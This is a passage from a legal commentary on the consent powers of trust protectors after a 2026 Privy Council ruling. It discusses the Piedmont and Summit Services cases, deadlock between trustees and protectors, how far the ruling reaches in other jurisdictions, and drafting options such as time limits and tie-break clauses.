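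The trustee in the case suggested that a protector should ask whether consent is in the best interests of "the beneficiaries as a whole", and Binnington saw some merit in the trustee's general approach. The phrase is harmless as a reminder to think about every beneficiary. But it needs more care because the Board has since held that a general duty to the whole class does not stop protectors from considering on its merits a payment that favours some of its members.

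### The rule against dictating

Binnington's criticism draws on the limit Birt had set in *Piedmont*. Birt said that a protector's discretion has a "narrower compass" than a trustee's. The protector may not force the trustee to adopt the protector's own decision by refusing to consent to anything else.

Birt thought that such conduct, besides being a misuse of the power, would almost certainly be bad for the beneficiaries because it would probably lead to deadlock.

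The rule leaves plenty of room for discussion. Birt thought that trustees and protectors should talk fully and openly, and that a protector need not just say yes or no. He may explain his concerns, and the trustee may change the proposal or persuade him that it is sound. He may even suggest figures. A suggestion becomes a problem when it turns into the only terms he will accept, which Birt thought a protector could convey either expressly or by implication.

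In Maya's case, the trustee might reduce its proposal from £1.5 million to £1 million and then to £600,000, and the protector might refuse each time. He could have a proper reason for each refusal, such as new problems the accountants have found with the restaurant. But if his only real objection is that the sum is not £300,000, he is making the trustee's decision for it, even if he never mentions that figure.

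### Did the Privy Council adopt the rule?

Briggs and Richards quoted Birt's passage in full but did not say they were adopting it. Macfarlanes treats their remark about protectors who cajole trustees as drawn from that passage. Both the remark and the passage concern a protector who uses his veto for the wrong purpose, but the Board described one who blocks a payment to get his way on some other matter, whereas Birt described one who blocks it to get a different payment.

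Briggs and Richards listed the constraints they had found on the protectors, including the duties about profit, conflict and proper purpose, and the professional duty of care. They did not list a rule against insisting on one outcome, but they did not need to decide whether there was one, because the parties had asked only whether the protectors could judge the merits at all.

Still, the judges probably agreed with Birt. They quoted him without criticism, treated his decision as more significant than the older cases, and reached the same result on similar deeds. They also said that trustees and protectors have a duty to seek common ground, and a protector who will accept only his own figure is not doing so. A court outside Jersey could reach Birt's rule through that duty or through the duty to use powers for their proper purpose.

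The rule might be slightly weaker outside Jersey. Birt started by comparing the protector's discretion with the trustee's and concluded that the protector's was narrower. The Board started with the ordinary meaning of a consent requirement, which it regarded as a veto with almost no limits, and then added the duties of a fiduciary. A protector who honestly believes that only one division would be fair to the family might argue that he is just judging each proposal on its merits. Birt would say he has taken over the trustee's job. The Board's judgment supports the same answer but does not state it explicitly.

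### What the trustee must tell the protector

A protector can judge a proposal properly only if he knows enough about it. Birt knew of no earlier court decision on what a trustee must tell a protector, and he started from a 2006 Jersey ruling about changes of trustee. Under that ruling, an outgoing trustee must promptly give its successor the relevant documents and answer reasonable questions, because it still owes the beneficiaries a duty to see that someone can run the trust properly.

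Birt thought the same principle applied to protectors. A trustee must give a protector who is a fiduciary any documents and information it holds that are reasonably necessary for his job. If the trustee will not, the protector can ask the court to enforce the duty.

The information a protector needs will vary. Birt started from the textbook *Holden on Trust Protectors*. A protector will normally need the trust deed, any later documents that changed its terms or appointed trustees and protectors, and the letters of wishes. He may also need accounts, investment papers, and minutes showing how the trustees or earlier protectors reached their decisions. Birt also cited *Lewin on Trusts*, which allows an exception where disclosure would be against the interests of the beneficiaries as a whole.

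The trustee's reasons are more contentious, because trustees do not generally have to explain a discretionary decision to a beneficiary. Jersey's trusts statute has a rule to this effect. The usual justification is that trustees could not speak frankly about family members who could read and dispute everything they said. For instance, a trustee might have given one grandson less because it doubted that he had stopped gambling.

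Birt held that this rule does not protect a trustee from a protector's questions, because a fiduciary protector's position is "completely different". He did not explain the differences, but the main ones are fairly clear. A beneficiary may use the trustee's reasons to argue for more money for himself, while a protector must use them for the beneficiaries. The protector must also make his own decision, and the trustee's reasons may help him do so.

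A trustee does not normally have to tell beneficiaries its reasons for a decision. They may still learn them if the trustee asks a court to approve the decision, because it should then explain its reasoning to the court. The Piedmont trustees produced detailed minutes and the papers their directors had considered.

Birt's distinction is less clear when the protector is also a beneficiary, as the father was when he served as the Piedmont Trust's first protector. Such a protector could ask for explanations that his children could not demand. His duty of loyalty would forbid him to use what he learned for his own benefit, but he could hardly forget it. Birt did not have to address this problem because by 2019 the protector was a professional company.

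Briggs and Richards did not quote this part of *Piedmont*. They said only that they would expect a trustee to keep the protector informed as a proposal developed and to ask for his views. The duty to give reasons therefore still rests mainly on Birt's decision. Courts elsewhere have good grounds to follow it now that the Board has chosen the wider role, because a protector who must judge the merits of a proposal will often need to know why the trustee supports it.

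### The Piedmont negotiation

The dispute over reasons in *Piedmont* arose during a long negotiation about how to divide the fund. The father had two sons, each with three adult children, and a daughter with one young child. Under the letters of wishes from 2000 and 2006, each child's branch of the family would receive an equal share (*per stirpes*). The trustees preferred to give more weight to the number of grandchildren (*per capita*).

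The adult grandchildren suggested giving all seven grandchildren 12 per cent each. The trustees did not accept this and made their own proposal in November 2019. The table compares these two divisions of the Piedmont Trust with the 2006 letter, which Birt treated as the relevant one, and with the trustees' final proposal. The branch totals are the sums of the individual shares.

| Who receives it | 2006 letter of wishes | Adult grandchildren's proposal | November 2019 proposal | January 2021 proposal |
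|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the father's three children | Nothing | 5.33% | 4.8% | 11% |
| Each of the sons' six children | 11.1% | 12% | 11.5% | 9% |
| The daughter's child | 33.3% | 12% | 16.6% | 13% |
| Each son's branch in total | 33.3% | 41.3% | 39.3% | 38% |
| The daughter's branch in total | 33.3% | 17.3% | 21.4% | 24% |

The smaller Riviera Trust was worth about $7 million. In November 2019 its trustees proposed to give 30 per cent to the father and 20 per cent to his long-standing companion, and to divide the rest equally among the seven grandchildren.

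The trustees sent their proposals to the protector on 15 November 2019. It replied on 27 February 2020 that it would not consent to them as they stood, and attached a list of questions from its lawyers about US tax, the letters of wishes and the trustees' reasons. Later letters showed that the protector wanted more information to decide whether it could consent, and had not finally refused.

In March the trustees' lawyers said that the trustees would provide facts and answer specific questions, but would not give their detailed reasoning. Birt held that this refusal was a mistake. The protector knew that the beneficiaries disagreed about the division and that the trustees were departing from the letters of wishes, so it could reasonably ask why.

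The reasons the trustees later gave for their final proposal show why the percentages alone were not enough. The letters were fifteen to twenty years old, and when they were written nobody knew how many grandchildren there would be. A division by branch would now give the daughter's child three times as much as each of her cousins, which the trustees thought unfair. Their proposal still gave her a somewhat larger share because she was young, might need support for her education, and had so far received less. A protector who saw only the figures could not tell whether the trustees had considered all this or had overlooked the letters.

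The father died in April 2020, and the parties needed more US tax advice, which took a long time. On 15 September the protector sent the email that later caused most of the argument. The protector wrote that it was increasingly uncomfortable with a division by head, and suggested one that gave much more weight to the three branches. But it acknowledged that the decision belonged to the trustees, and offered its suggestion as "an indication of the protector's thinking".

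Renouf, for the adult grandchildren, argued that the protector had gone too far by naming a division to which it would consent. Birt agreed that the protector would have exceeded its powers if it had indicated that it would accept no other division, but he read the email as part of a normal exchange of views.

In November 2020 the trustees invited further submissions from the family, and on 12 January 2021 they sent the protector a new proposal with a detailed explanation. The proposal would give the father's companion $500,000 from the Riviera Trust and divide the rest equally among the grandchildren. Each of the father's children would now receive 11 per cent of the Piedmont Trust. The protector consented in principle on 10 February, two days after the trustees' boards had approved the proposal.

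The protector got only a little of the change it had asked for. The daughter's branch gained 2.6 percentage points, or about $900,000 at the fund's value shortly before the hearing, but would still be about $3.2 million short of a third of the fund. The larger change was between generations, with the father's three children now sharing 33 per cent instead of 14.4 per cent. This mattered most to the daughter, who owed the trust about $1.35 million. The first proposal would have done little more than cancel her debt, whereas the new one would leave her with about $2.5 million after the debt. The trustees wanted her to have some ready money, and gave her brothers equal shares to treat all three alike.

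Birt concluded that the protector had not been dictating terms, because it consented to a division so different from the one it had suggested. This is good evidence, but it does not show what the protector would have done if the trustees had kept to their first proposal. It is also unclear how much the trustees' explanation helped. After more than a year of correspondence, the protector agreed within a month of receiving the explanation, but it received new percentages at the same time.

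The adult grandchildren also criticised the trustees for changing their minds. Birt thought that if trustees knew the protector would not consent, it was perfectly proper for them to reconsider their proposal and either keep it or change it to meet the protector's concerns. They still had to make that decision themselves, just as they would if a settlor had written to tell them what he wanted.

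## When the protector refuses

The Piedmont trustees eventually found a division that their protector would accept. If they had not, their options would have depended on why the protector refused. A court can overturn a refusal that breaches the protector's duties. It is much less clear that a court can help if the protector has acted properly and disagrees with the trustee.

### Challenging a flawed refusal

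Birt thought it clear that a trustee could go to court if it considered a refusal irrational or otherwise legally flawed. The judge would then treat the protector's decision much as he treats a trustee's decision on a blessing application, asking whether a reasonable protector, acting in good faith and considering the right things, could have refused. The trustee therefore has to show that the refusal was flawed. Proving that the payment was a good idea does not help much, because a reasonable protector might still have refused it.

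Even the supporters of the wider role accept these limits. Taube, for the B branch, conceded that protectors must act rationally, in good faith and in what they believe to be the beneficiaries' best interests, according to Gloster's judgment in the Bermuda Court of Appeal, which the Government of Bermuda publishes. Gloster also quoted the older Bermuda case about a protector who would not let a beneficiary see trust accounts. Nobody in that case argued that he could refuse capriciously, and the court held that he was under the same constraints as the trustees, even though the deed said he owed no fiduciary duty to anyone. A settlor who releases a protector from fiduciary duty may therefore not have freed him to refuse on a whim.

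A trustee will find it hard to challenge a refusal without knowing the reasons. In the Summit Services case, Binnington could criticise the protector in detail because its minutes recorded the factors it considered and the weight it gave them. A protector who writes only "consent refused" is harder to criticise, though a court might wonder whether the protector had considered the request at all.

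A successful challenge may not produce the payment either. The X Trusts deeds require "prior written consent", and the trustee still lacks it after a court overturns the protector's refusal. Birt did not say what should happen next. If consent is the only reasonable answer, the court could presumably order the protector to give it. If either answer is reasonable, the natural course is for the protector, or a replacement, to decide again properly. A protector who refused Maya's payment without opening the accountants' report could then read it and refuse again for good reasons.

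### When both decisions are reasonable

If Maya's protector has proper reasons for refusing consent to the £1.5 million payment, and the trustee reconsiders but still wants to make it, neither has done anything wrong.

If the protector had the narrow role, a deadlock could hardly last. He and the trustee would both be asking whether reasonable trustees could make the payment, and a judge could answer that on a blessing application. Some disputes would remain, because a protector might honestly believe that the trustee was badly informed, and the trust would have to pay for the hearing. But after the hearing the protector would know whether he had to consent.

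A court's blessing does not settle a dispute with a wider-role protector, because he may refuse a payment that the court considers rational. Gloster wanted a "clear red line" between refusals that a trustee could and could not challenge, and thought it highly unsatisfactory to leave this to the court on the evidence in each case. Green, for the A branch, said that the protector would hold the "whip hand" in any negotiation. These criticisms are fair. The test of what a reasonable protector could decide draws a line, but a trustee will often be unable to predict which side a refusal falls on.

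Birt admitted that the wider role carried a greater risk of deadlock, and called this a natural consequence of the settlor's decision to have a protector. A settlor who requires consent for a payment must have meant to prevent the payment without it. Briggs and Richards agreed, writing that a protector with the wider role is ultimately there to prevent major transactions he considers inappropriate, so the possibility of deadlock is "deliberately built into the structure".

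This is convincing for a payment like Maya's. If the protector refuses, the trust carries on as before, which is the purpose of a veto. It is less convincing when the trustee cannot simply leave things as they are. Suppose another company bids for OpCo and the shareholders must vote by Friday. Read literally, paragraph 3 of the X Trusts schedule means that the trustees need consent both to vote and not to vote. If the protectors agreed to neither, the trustees would have no permitted course, which no settlor can have wanted.

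### Can a court break the deadlock?

When trustees must act unanimously, one dissenter can block a decision, but a court can break the deadlock. The Jersey court recognised this power in *Garnham v PC* (2012), and the UK Supreme Court approved that decision in *Children's Investment Fund Foundation v Attorney General* (2020). Birt thought it might be arguable that the court had a similar power where a trustee and a protector were deadlocked. He raised the possibility only for a complete deadlock that was causing "real damage" to the beneficiaries, and left it open because he had heard no argument about it.

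In the Supreme Court case, a charity's trustees had surrendered to the court the decision whether to make a very large grant, and the High Court approved it. The grant also needed the vote of a member of the charitable company, who was a fiduciary, and the Supreme Court ordered him to vote in favour. Gloster cited the case against the idea that a fiduciary with a power of consent has an absolute veto. But the High Court had decided for itself that the grant was in the charity's best interests. A judge who blesses a trustee's decision finds only that a reasonable trustee could have made it, and that finding does not necessarily oblige a protector to consent.

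Other cases suggest that a court can act in place of a protector. In *Rawcliffe v Steele*, the Isle of Man judges thought that the court could exercise the power of consent itself in an extreme case, where appointing a protector would not solve the problem. In the *B Trust* case, about a £50,000 payment and confidential information, the Jersey court dispensed with consent because it had "no doubt" that the protectors would have agreed if they had seen the evidence. Neither court overrode a protector who had considered a proposal and properly refused it. Taube read the older cases to mean that a court may not dispense with a consent the deed requires unless there is a special statute or exceptional circumstances.

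The comparison with trustees is also imperfect. When trustees must be unanimous and cannot agree, they have made no decision, so the court makes one. When a protector refuses consent, it and the trustee have each made a decision, and the deed provides that the trustee may not act. A court that broke the deadlock would also need a basis for choosing between them. If it sided with the trustee whenever the trustee's decision was rational, the protector would be left with the narrow role. If it weighed the merits itself, it would be making a decision that the settlor had given to others. Birt's condition of real damage would keep such interventions rare. The Piedmont family might have met it if the settlor had become gravely ill, with large US tax bills due to follow his death.

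Briggs and Richards quoted Birt's tentative passage without comment, and their own discussion of deadlock mentions only the duty to look for common ground. Citing the Privy Council as having confirmed that a court can break this kind of deadlock therefore overstates its decision. The Privy Council did not reject such a power either, because the parties had asked only what role the protectors had.

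### Summit Services

Binnington had a chance to decide the point in 2024. The four Summit trusts were to become ten, so that each branch of the family could have its own. The Jersey court approved the division among the four main groups in May 2021 and the terms of the new trusts a year later. By the hearing, three groups had largely separated. In the fourth, the two brothers and their sister could not agree on their shares.

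The trustee valued the group's assets at about £20.8 million. An equal division would give each sibling's trust about £6.9 million. Under their late father's plan, the sister's trust would get £1.8 million and each brother's about £9.5 million. The trustee decided on equal shares in March 2023, and the protector refused consent.

The brothers argued that the trustee had given too little weight to the wishes of the settlor and their father. They also argued that they had sacrificed pay to work in the family business, and one of them put his claim at £493,085. Binnington noted that the unequal split would make the sister's side bear the whole cost of compensating the brothers, although their work was for the wider family. The settlor had also not asked for unequal shares among his grandchildren, and none of the other groups had followed the principles the brothers relied on. Binnington found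 the trustee's decision reasonable and blessed it.

Binnington was more cautious about the refusal. In its written argument, the trustee had asked the court to consider whether the refusal was proper and, if it was not, to order the protector to consent or give directions to break the deadlock. But the trustee had made no formal application about the protector's decision, and the protector had not asked the court to bless it. Binnington declined to make any order, mindful that courts are slow to interfere with a fiduciary's discretion.

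The trustee had also suggested that a court could overturn a flawed refusal. If the refusal was proper, it suggested, the court could send the parties back to talk or, by analogy with deadlocked trustees, direct the protector how to use its power. Binnington saw "some merit" in this approach but expressly did not rule on it. His remark will encourage trustees who want a court to break a deadlock, but it does not establish that a court can do so.

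The court's blessing showed that the trustee could properly choose equal shares, but the division still could not go ahead without the protector's "prior or simultaneous consent", which the deeds required. The trustee had only an assurance from the protector's lawyer that the protector would consider the court's comments carefully.

*In The Representation Of Summit Services* (2024), an article by the offshore law firm Collas Crill, correctly reports that the court did not break the deadlock. It describes the dispute as the kind Birt discussed, between two competing decisions. But Birt was discussing two rational decisions, and Binnington never found the refusal rational. He thought the protector had behaved like a co-trustee, which might have been a ground for setting the refusal aside if anyone had applied to the court.

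Collas Crill also writes that the court urged the protector to focus on whether the trustee's decision was reasonable, which sounds like the narrow role. But the solicitors Holland and Walton note more exactly that Binnington declined to decide the scope of a protector's power of consent.

### Ways out

Continuing to talk is usually the cheapest way to resolve a refusal, and the Board regards it as a duty in any case. The Summit protector invited the trustee to make alternative proposals that might lead to a negotiated agreement. This was not promising for that family, because a director of the trustee had told the court that neither side in an argument would compromise and that some of the quarrels went back twenty years or more. If a protector waits for everyone to agree, any family member who refuses to compromise can block a decision.

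A revised proposal worked in *Piedmont*, and a revision need not cover everything at once. The Summit trustee separated the other three groups while the siblings were still arguing. It might also propose an initial £1.8 million for the sister's trust and leave the rest for later, since her brothers accept that she should have at least that much. The protector would still have to consent, and the trustee would have to make clear that the first payment did not settle her final share.

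If the deed allows it, as the X Trusts deeds do, the protector can waive the consent requirement. This suits a protector who has doubts about a payment but does not want to be the one to stop it. It does not help the trustee if the protector is determined to refuse, and a protector who waives consent must still be loyal to the beneficiaries.

A protector can also ask the court to examine the protector's own decision. Bedell Cristin's *Royal Court of Guernsey blesses "onshoring" of trusts for non-financial benefit* (2026) describes a corporate protector that did this before replacing the Guernsey trustees of trusts worth about £192 million with a trustee in the UK. (The court also called these the X Trusts, but they are not the Bermuda trusts of that name.) A protector could presumably ask the court to bless a refusal too. The court's blessing would protect the protector from criticism, but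 the trustee would still be unable to pay.

When a trustee surrenders a decision to the court, it can surrender only its own discretion. Unless the protector surrenders its power too, the deed will still require the protector's consent even if the judge decides that Maya should have £1.5 million. The Supreme Court's charity case would then be much more useful to the trustee, because a judge would have decided on the merits what was best for the beneficiaries. A protector who still refused would have to explain how refusing served them. It is unclear whether the reasoning in a charity case extends to a private family trust.

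The court can also replace the protector. In 2019, a judge in Bermuda treated *Rawcliffe* as authority for this power. Mondaq's *Removal of a protector* reports that in *Billevese* the Guernsey court removed one class of protectors and appointed others, without choosing between the narrow and wider roles. But a single reasonable refusal is unlikely to show that keeping the protector would harm the running of the trust. A new protector would also have to consider the proposal independently, and might refuse too.

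Sometimes the protector can replace the trustee instead, but the proper purpose rule bars him from dismissing a trustee merely to install one that will propose what he wants. Similarly, trustees who can fill a vacant protectorship should not choose someone for being compliant.

The deed determines what happens if the protector resigns and nobody takes over. Under the X Trusts schedule, the trustees do not need consent while there is no protector. The Piedmont Trust still required consent. When the daughter asked for a division in September 2016, the trustees did nothing, partly because they had no protector. The court chose one in June 2017, but the settlors' notices revoking the trusts then delayed the appointment. The court later found that the father had procured those notices by undue influence. The new protector took office only in January 2019.

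### What happens to the beneficiaries meanwhile

While a refusal stands, the trustee keeps the property and manages it under the existing terms. It can still propose other payments, but it must seek consent wherever the deed requires it. In *Summit*, the assets of the siblings' group stay in a single trust for all three families, although everyone involved wanted to separate them.

How much this matters depends on what the beneficiaries need. None of the three siblings had returned the trustee's questionnaire about their finances, so the trustee assumed that none had a particular need for the money. Maya could lose her chance at the half share if her friend sold it to someone else while the trustee and protector were writing to each other.

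Delay can also favour one side. The B branch of the X family opposed the two-to-one division, and the trusts remain undivided as long as the protectors refuse consent. While the branch that wants a change waits, the trust may be paying for the dispute. In *Summit*, Binnington ordered the trustee's costs to be paid from the trust, subject to any objection within fourteen days, and left the other parties' costs to be decided later.

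## How far the 2026 ruling reaches, and how to draft around it

The parties asked the Board a general question about what a fiduciary protector should do when a deed requires his consent but does not tell him how to decide. The Board answered it by interpreting a single settlement, which Mr X's sister made in March 1951, together with the protector schedule that its trustees added in May 1994. Everyone had agreed to argue about this settlement and let the answer determine the meaning of the others. Briggs and Richards accordingly found in favour of the wider role "for the Protectors of these trusts".

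Anyone who relies on the decision for a different trust is therefore arguing by analogy. The analogy is closest if the protector is a fiduciary and the deed lists the acts that need consent, uses ordinary wording and does not tell the protector how to decide.

### Other deeds with similar wording

Mishcon de Reya's *A blessing and a curse* (2026) concludes that most protectors' powers will be wide, because the X Trusts deeds were in a fairly standard form. This inference is fair because the Board started from the ordinary effect of a consent requirement, which is the same in any deed. The Board used the clauses on waiver and joint protectors only to confirm a conclusion it had already reached, so a shorter deed without them would probably have the same effect.

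A deed that requires consent for almost everything the trustee does is a harder case. The Board thought the X Trusts' short list of important decisions pointed to the wider role, and a long list would not. Judging the merits of every repair bill would also add much more work for the protector. But a court would still need something in the deed that confined the protector to checking lawfulness, and a long list may not be enough.

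Collas Crill's *Mind the gap* (2026) expects silent deeds to give protectors the wider role, but still advises lawyers to check the natural meaning of each deed's words.

Macfarlanes concludes more broadly that courts may hold trustees to the words of a deed even if the result is "profoundly impractical", and advises trustees to review all their deeds, not just the protector clauses. The advice is sensible, but the Board did not think its ruling was impractical. It expected little delay and only a small extra cost for these trusts.

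### Bermuda, Cayman and Jersey

Bermuda's courts must follow the ruling. A Bermudian judge may still find that a deed with different wording gives the protector the narrow role, but can no longer treat that role as the default that applies unless the deed clearly gives him more power.

Between September 2021 and March 2026, protectors of Bermudian trusts had good reason to think they had to consent to any lawful and rational proposal. Some may have agreed to payments they thought unwise. The Board did not discuss whether anyone could now challenge those payments. A beneficiary who tried would have difficulty because the trustee had obtained the written consent the deed required.

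The Privy Council is also the final court of appeal for the Cayman Islands. According to Cayman Compass' *Privy Council ruling has major implications for Cayman's trusts* (2026), nobody had tested the ruling in the Cayman courts by March 2026, but a local trusts lawyer expected it to be highly persuasive there.

Ogier's *Clarifying the protector's role* (2026) explains that the ruling does not bind Jersey's courts but reinforces *Piedmont*, which had already given protectors the wider role. This matters because *Piedmont* was a Royal Court decision that a higher Jersey court could have overruled. Anyone who now wants to restore the narrow role in Jersey would probably have to persuade the Privy Council to change its mind.

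Jersey also has more detailed law than Bermuda on how a protector should behave. Birt's rule against insisting on one outcome, and his ruling that trustees must explain their reasons to a fiduciary protector, do not depend on the Board's judgment. Holland and Walton report that the Royal Court in the Summit Services case described the protector's office as subsidiary to the trustee's. That remark now fits better with Birt's view that a protector may judge a proposal but may not take over the trustee's decision. A lawyer might once have cited it to support the narrow role, as Kawaley relied on the ancillary nature of the protectors' powers in Bermuda.

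### Guernsey

No Guernsey court seems to have decided the question. The June 2026 article *A V C [2026] UKPC 11*, by Caen and Hall, says the Royal Court left the law there unsettled.

In August 2025 the court removed one class of protectors in the *Billevese* case, which Collas Crill's *Trusts* (2026) calls *Bernheim v Krummenacher*. The trust's single beneficiary had a very different tax position from the previous one, so the trustee proposed to change how the investments were managed. The protectors in that class had personal interests in the investment management companies and resisted the change. The law firm Walkers reports that the judge removed them because relations with the beneficiary had irretrievably broken down and this was harming the trust. The scope of their consent powers did not affect the decision, and a protector who puts his own interests first breaches his duty in either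 role.

Caen and Hall also point to sections 15(2)(a) and 32(3)(a) of the Trusts (Guernsey) Law 2007, under which holding or using a power of consent does not make someone a trustee.

These provisions answer one possible objection to the wider role, that a protector who judges the merits effectively becomes a trustee and should have a trustee's liabilities. They do not show which role a protector has, since a protector with the narrow role is not a trustee either. Caen and Hall claim only that the Board's ruling is consistent with the statute, which is right.

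One reason to expect the wider role in Guernsey is that its courts usually give weight to Jersey decisions. Caen and Hall think the courts might well have followed *Piedmont* without the Board's help, though they admit this is speculative. They add that few settlors would expect a trusted adviser to have to consent just because the trustees had acted reasonably.

In *Consent as control*, its commentary on the ruling, Walkers advises trustees of Guernsey trusts that they may now assume a deed that doesn't specify the protector's role gives the wider one. Walkers relies partly on the Board's "express endorsement" of Birt's reasoning. That phrase is a little too strong, because the Board never said that it adopted his reasons. The advice is still sound, since a Guernsey court that chose the narrow role would risk reversal by the Privy Council.

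### England and the Isle of Man

English judges have more freedom in theory, but under *Willers v Joyce* they would normally depart from a Privy Council decision only to follow a higher English court, and no such court has ruled on protectors' consent powers. The only English decision, *PTNZ*, was made by a master and reached the same result as the Privy Council, so a High Court judge has no conflicting English authority to follow.

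An English judge would also have little reason to disagree. All five members of the Board were UK Supreme Court judges, and they relied mainly on that court's decisions about interpretation. English law governs most of the X Trusts, and nobody argued that the answer depended on which law applied, although Mishcon de Reya describes the issue as one of Bermudian law.

The Supreme Court also said in *Willers v Joyce* that when the Privy Council departs from an earlier decision of a higher English court, it can direct English courts to treat its own decision as English law. The Privy Council gave no such direction about protectors, and it had no contrary English decision to displace.

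The position in the Isle of Man is similar in practice. DQ's *Trust Protectors After the Privy Council* describes Privy Council decisions as highly persuasive and often decisive there.

### Later cases

By late July 2026, no prominent case had applied or distinguished the ruling. Mishcon de Reya's article of 28 July discusses the ruling's consequences but names no such case. Neither that article nor Caen and Hall's mentions any legislation in response.

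The Guernsey court recently blessed a protector's decision to replace the trustees with one in the UK (*In the matter of the X Trusts* [2026] GRC 034). The case concerned a power that the protector could use on its own initiative, so it does not show what a protector should do with a trustee's proposal. Bedell Cristin sees the case as part of a trend towards more active protectors, but *Protector's decision to onshore trusts to pay more taxes* (Edwards and Nel, 2025) described what appears to be the same decision six months before the Board ruled.

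Mishcon de Reya expects that protectors will seldom ask a court to bless a refusal, because a refusal is rarely momentous and the trustee might contest the application to defend its own decision. The firm thinks a protector is more likely to consent to a very large transaction on condition that the trustee first obtains the court's blessing. That condition is easier to justify than one about who should be paid, because it leaves the choice of proposal with the trustee. But it adds the cost of a hearing, and the protector would still have to judge the merits himself, because the court would check only whether the trustee's decision was rational.

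### Protectors who are not fiduciaries

The law firm Mills & Reeve notes that a protector's powers may be fiduciary or personal, depending on the deed and the governing law. In the past they were often personal, which helped settlors keep control. The holder of a personal power does not owe a fiduciary's duty of loyalty.

The Board did not have to decide when a protector is a fiduciary, because both branches of the X family accepted that their protectors were. Collas Crill therefore goes too far in suggesting that a protector with a wide power of consent will be a fiduciary by default.

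There is even less reason to give a non-fiduciary protector the narrow role. Most of the limits the Board found on the X Trusts veto came from the protectors' fiduciary duties, so a protector without those duties has fewer limits on its veto.

It still has some, as Bermuda's Court of Appeal showed in 2013 in *Re an Application for Information about a Trust*, the case of the protector who would not let a beneficiary see trust accounts. The deed released him from fiduciary duty and from liability for anything short of fraud or dishonesty. But Evans, who gave the main judgment, held that he had to decide "in the interests of the trust and of its beneficiaries". Evans referred to the view in textbooks that a court's general power to keep trusts working properly lets it intervene even against a protector who owes no fiduciary duties.

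It is uncertain how much this would help Maya if the protector were not a fiduciary and refused to let her have £1.5 million for the restaurant. Evans thought it fundamental that beneficiaries can get the information they need to enforce a trust, and he saw no sign that the settlor had meant to deprive them of it. If a protector could withhold that information at will, the trustee might never have to account to anyone. Maya has no comparable right to the money, so a court might be less willing to question the refusal.

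Macfarlanes reports that some families responded to the Board's ruling by asking to make the protector's power personal, so that he could refuse for any reason. The firm thinks this may work if the protector is the settlor, but warns that in most cases it creates a worse problem, because there may be no remedy if the protector misuses the power. The Bermuda case suggests that a court could sometimes intervene. In *PTNZ*, too, both sides accepted that a protector who denied being a fiduciary could not use his power for a purpose the settlor had not intended. But a family would have to pay for a lawsuit to find out how far those limits go, even if it followed Ogier's advice to state in the deed whether each power is fiduciary or personal.

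### Four clauses and what they cost

A drafter who does not want to leave the deed silent can choose from several kinds of clause. In the table, the narrow clause adapts the description that the X Trusts trustees put to the Bermuda court, and the wide clause adapts one from a Cayman trust. The time limit and the tie-break are invented examples.

| Aim | What the clause might provide |
|---|---|
| Narrow role | The protector must consent if he is satisfied that reasonable, properly informed trustees could make the proposal and that it is a proper use of their power. He may comment on its merits but may not refuse because of them. |
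| Wider role | The protector, acting as a fiduciary, may give or refuse consent at his discretion, even if reasonable, properly informed trustees could make the proposal. |
| Time limit | If the protector does not reply within 28 days of receiving the proposal and the papers he reasonably needs, his silence counts as written consent. |
| Tie-break | If the trustee and protector still disagree after 60 days, an independent trust lawyer decides whether the proposal may go ahead without the protector's consent. |

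Under the narrow clause, the family loses its protection against lawful but unwise payments. The clause also suits a professional protector better than a family friend, who would probably need legal advice to apply it. The drafter could reduce disputes by requiring the protector to consent once the trustee has obtained a court's blessing.

The wide clause comes from *In the matter of the B Trust* (Kawaley, 2024), a Cayman case unconnected with the Jersey B Trust. A professional trustee wanted to move the assets of an unwieldy old trust into a new one with simpler terms. Both adult beneficiaries and the protector supported the plan. The new deed would let the protector refuse consent even to a reasonable proposal. Kawaley, who had chosen the narrow role for the X Trusts less than three years earlier, called this clause "an elegant example" of how clearer language could avoid the uncertainty.

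The clause shows that even careful drafters can make mistakes. As the judgment quotes it, the comparison is with "properly formed" trustees, which presumably should read "properly informed".

Where courts follow the Board, this clause mostly confirms what the deed would mean without it. It is easy to include and may prevent an argument if the trust later moves somewhere the question is still open. The role itself brings the expense. Macfarlanes advises settlors who want a protector in this role to consider fees, access to information, protection from liability and succession. Most of the X Trusts deeds gave the protectors no indemnity, and a careful professional might refuse to judge large payments without one.

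A time limit stops a slow protector from delaying a decision indefinitely, but it could also treat a careful protector as having consented. In *Piedmont*, the protector took 104 days to reply to the November 2019 proposals. If a 28-day limit had run from the day it received them, its silence would have counted as consent in mid-December, before it had asked for the trustees' reasons. Under the clause in the table, time would run only once the protector had the papers it needed, but the trustee and protector could then argue about whether that had happened. A protector might also refuse on the twenty-seventh day just to keep its options open.

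The drafter could instead treat silence as a refusal. This would preserve the veto but reward a protector who neglected his role, and the trustee would gain only a definite date on which to seek a court's help.

A tie-break is the most expensive of the four because a third professional has to read the papers. It also needs a test for the independent lawyer to apply. If the lawyer asks only whether the trustee's decision was reasonable, the trustee will nearly always win and the protector will in effect have the narrow role. If the lawyer judges the merits, the final decision belongs to someone who may know nothing about the family, which is what settlors appoint protectors to avoid. As a compromise, the lawyer could be allowed to override a refusal only if the refusal would seriously harm the beneficiaries, much as Birt suggested for a court.

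Paragraph 13 of the X Trusts schedule offers a cheaper model by letting the trustees go ahead after consulting joint protectors who disagree with each other. A drafter could extend the rule to disagreements between trustee and protector, but the protector would then have only a right to delay the decision and express his views.

Despite these drawbacks, some families will want a tie-break. Collas Crill doubts that two fiduciaries who have each reached a reasonable decision can be expected to compromise, and thinks an instruction to resolve their disagreement would be of little use when a decision is urgent. Macfarlanes points out that a deadline can make a refusal final, for instance when shareholders must vote on a particular day. A 60-day procedure would be too slow in that case. The deed could instead let the trustee vote as it thinks best if the protector has not agreed to a course by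 the day before.

Ogier cites the Cayman case to support both deadlock mechanisms and clear consent clauses. Kawaley praises only the consent clause and does not discuss deadlock, so drafters still lack a judge's view of how a tie-break should work.

### Changing an existing deed

Caen and Hall note that trustees may be able to amend an unclear deed if they have the power to do so. Macfarlanes expects many families to want such amendments because it thinks many protector powers will no longer be worth their cost. The firm has an interest in this prediction, since its client argued that the wider role was wasteful and lost the case.

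An amendment can be difficult if the trustee and protector are already in dispute. A trustee that used its power of amendment to narrow the protector's role just before asking for consent could be accused of using it for an improper purpose. Macfarlanes cites *Grand View v Wong*, a 2022 Privy Council decision under which courts identify a power's purpose from objective evidence of what the settlor intended when creating the trust.

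In the Cayman case, the trustee avoided amending the old deed by moving the assets to a new trust. The old deed allowed this if the new trust benefited at least one existing beneficiary and had a corresponding maximum duration. Elsewhere, such a transfer may itself need the protector's consent.

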